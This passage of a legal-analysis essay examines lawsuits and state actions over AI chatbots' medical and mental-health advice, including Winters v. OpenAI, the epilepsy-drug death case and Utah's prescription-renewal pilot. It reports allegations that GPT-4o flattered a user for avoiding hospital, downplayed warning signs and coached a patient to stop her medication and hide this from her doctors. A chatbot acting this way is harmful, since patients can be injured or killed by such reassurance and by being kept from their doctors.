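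The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, and that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product claims where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in the chatbot's output.

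That distinction could be difficult to apply to medical advice. A missing age check is plainly part of the app's design. An answer that tells a man with crushing chest pain to rest is something the app expresses, but it may also result from a design that rewards reassurance. The court never had to resolve this, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss, but not that the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

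Families suing OpenAI have made similar claims. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, also after a teenager's suicide. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they claimed both strict liability and negligence for design defects and for failure to warn. A jury could therefore find the company liable because it behaved carelessly, or because the product was too dangerous however carefully the company behaved.

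The family also pointed to a possible safer design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. This supports the argument that blocking was technically possible, but despair is much harder to recognise than song lyrics. Blocking the conversation might also leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

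### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. He had used GPT-4o for months to make sense of long-standing health problems that several doctors had largely dismissed. He alleges that the chatbot diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system, wrote him a recovery plan and told him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement. It allegedly told him that his dizzy spells would not count as serious until he had another eight to ten. When he mentioned that people in his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

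On 13 July 2025, Winters told the chatbot about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was very likely a minor part of his existing problems. Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. He survived, but says he lost his job and home and faces years of recovery.

If the transcript is as Winters describes it, the advice looks careless whatever happened next. New groin tenderness in someone who has hardly moved for weeks can be a sign of a clot, and a competent doctor would want to rule that out. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that his lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. In the complaint, though, they rely mostly on product liability and on what a "reasonably prudent technology company" would have done. Under that standard, the jury would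 consider how OpenAI tested the model and warned its users, as well as the reply about the groin pain.

Causation is more open to dispute. In the complaint, Winters alleges that his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the embolism, but The Next Web reports that they said immobility had probably made it worse. If he would have had a smaller clot anyway, OpenAI might owe him for only part of his injury. But he alleges that the chatbot's advice harmed him in two ways, by encouraging him to keep still and by discouraging him from getting help.

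Winters's lawyers also rely on a doctrine called negligence per se. If someone breaks a law meant to prevent a certain kind of harm, and that harm follows, California courts presume the person was careless. The defendant must then prove that it took due care. Winters says OpenAI broke the law against practising medicine without a licence.

That argument would bring the case much closer to an outcome standard. A licensing law forbids unlicensed medical advice whether it is good or bad. If the assistant's reply to Ben counted as practising medicine, so did its identical reply to Ana, and a court would presume that both were careless. Only Ben's family would have an injury to sue over, his death, so their claim would depend on whether the reply caused it and whether the developer could prove that it had taken care.

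The dates are a problem for Winters's second licensing argument, which relies on a California law against AI systems that imply their advice comes from a licensed professional. By his own account, that law became operative around 1 January 2026, more than five months after his embolism.

Winters's lawyers also cite a study in which researchers put 60 medical scenarios to OpenAI's ChatGPT Health under 16 sets of conditions, producing 960 replies. ChatGPT Health missed more than half of the emergencies. This is relevant to whether OpenAI's health products are safe now, but it is weaker evidence about Winters's own case, because he used GPT-4o in 2025, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026.

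Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. A jury may find this response less convincing from OpenAI than from a company whose product rarely discussed health, because OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and has built a feature for them. No court has ruled on whether Winters's allegations are true.

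Besides damages, Winters wants a court to order OpenAI to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. He also wants ChatGPT to refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, and to end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. These restrictions could produce an extreme form of defensive advice. Before ending a conversation with a man who described crushing chest pain, the chatbot would need to tell him to call an ambulance, and a strict ban on diagnosis might stop it from explaining why.

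### Lawsuits over medication

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. They allege that she feared her seizure medicine, lamotrigine, was making it hard for her to find words when she needed to interview for a new job to stay in the United States. GPT-4o allegedly gave her a schedule for cutting her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero in 25 days, told her to hide it from her doctors and encouraged her to continue when she had seizures.

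*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes earlier conversations about an antidepressant. Wan asked whether they could cut the pills without telling her doctor, and ChatGPT reportedly replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that". It called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the *New York Times* they had never heard.

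As in Winters's case, a reviewer could judge the alleged conduct without knowing how it ended. A competent doctor might agree to change a drug that interfered with a patient's speech, but would watch for seizures and reconsider if they got worse. Encouraging a patient to hide the change keeps it from the people most likely to notice if it goes wrong.

Proving that the advice caused her death could be harder. The family's lawyers say the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (Colliander, 2026, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*). This can also happen to people who take their medicine, and Dupré reports that Wan had been having seizures almost daily since about 2021. Causation therefore depends on how much stopping the drug raised her risk. If it tripled the risk during those weeks, the chance that stopping caused her death is two in three. If it raised the risk by half, the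 chance is one in three, and under the ordinary rule her parents would recover nothing.

EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes the parents' product liability claims and notes that no court has tested the alleged link between tapering off the drug and her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents also allege ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI replied that the version Wan used is no longer available and that newer versions respond better in sensitive and urgent situations.

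Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that OpenAI gave nearly the same answer to the family of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose. Replacing the model may protect later users, but it doesn't show that the old one was safe when Wan and Nelson used it. The improvement might suggest that a safer design was possible, although courts often restrict the use of later repairs as evidence so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

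David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, has filed a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor's advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT.

These lawsuits are poor evidence of how often chatbots give dangerous advice. Lawyers choose cases with severe injuries and damaging transcripts, and people whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor have no reason to sue. But the suits can provide a detailed record of how a conversation went wrong over several months, which tests of single replies tend to miss. Winters, for instance, alleges that the longer he talked with ChatGPT, the less often it told him to consult a doctor.

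### State lawsuits over safety claims

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separately but coordinated their actions, using the same lawyers and many identical passages. The Florida Attorney General had brought a similar case in June.

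The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They describe harms including delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The cases are at an early stage.

Claims like these are based on an alleged mismatch between what a company told the public and what its product does. A state suing over deception generally doesn't have to prove that a particular reply injured a particular person, so it avoids most of the problems of proving causation that Wan's parents face. It may still need outcome rates to show that a statement about safety was misleading. If a chatbot answers ten million people and gives dangerous advice to 1,000 of them, 99.99 per cent of users receive none. Whether "safe" was a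 fair description depends on how bad the 1,000 replies were and on what a parent would have taken the word to mean.

This approach is also weak as a standard of care, because a company could comply by making more modest safety claims without changing the chatbot. That would not help users who never read the claims.

### An AI system that renews prescriptions

Utah has also allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions, which normally requires a doctor. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, that covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions but excludes opioid painkillers and ADHD drugs. The AI asks about symptoms and side effects, then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor.

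Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI can renew that class by itself. This process check should reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2 per cent by the rule of three.

Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI system and holds the AI to the same level of responsibility as a doctor. Insurance reduces the risk that the company can't pay an injured patient. If the insurer raises the premium after too many injuries, it would also be judging the AI by its rate of bad outcomes, without making Doctronic pay for every one.

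In its most widely reported result, which predates the pilot, the company said its AI had chosen the same treatment plan as human clinicians in 496 of 500 urgent care cases (99.2 per cent). That figure doesn't show who was right in the other four cases, or whether both were wrong in some of the 496. Urgent care also differs from renewing a medicine that someone has taken for years. A better test would compare patients in the pilot with similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions, counting missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

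### What developers have reason to do

Each of these rules gives developers a reason to build or record some things and avoid others.

| Rule | Reason to build or record | Reason to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's policy defence | Proof that staff followed the filed policy | Precise promises in the policy |
| Illinois and Nevada laws | Tools that licensed therapists control | Calling a product therapy |
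| American design-defect claims | Safer designs, and evidence of their costs and benefits | Features that keep people talking without helping them |
| Failure-to-warn claims | Specific warnings at the moment of risk | Relying on one general disclaimer |
| EU directive | Logs and test results that the company can disclose | Gaps in the records, and delayed safety updates |
| State deception claims | Evidence for each claim of safety | Broad claims of safety |
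| Doctronic pilot | Physician reviews, and data that an insurer can price | Renewals outside the approved list |

The law can give developers reasons both to keep test records and to avoid running tests. Suppose a developer tests the question about the pulse and finds that asking it would halve deaths among people like Ben. The test is good evidence of care if the developer adds the question, but otherwise it could help a claimant in California prove that a safer design existed. A developer that expects to reject the change may therefore prefer not to run the test. Under the EU directive, a court could presume that the product was defective if the developer lost or withheld the results, but that presumption is harder to apply if the test was never run.

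None of these rules clearly requires the developer of a general assistant to find out whether people recovered after taking its advice, which developers would do under Diamantis's incident-rate standard. Utah's testing procedure comes closest, but it applies only to mental health chatbots and only if the supplier wants the defence. Developers also have a reason not to follow up users. A developer that phoned a sample of them two weeks later might learn about deaths like Ben's in time to change the advice, but it would also create evidence for the families' lawyers.
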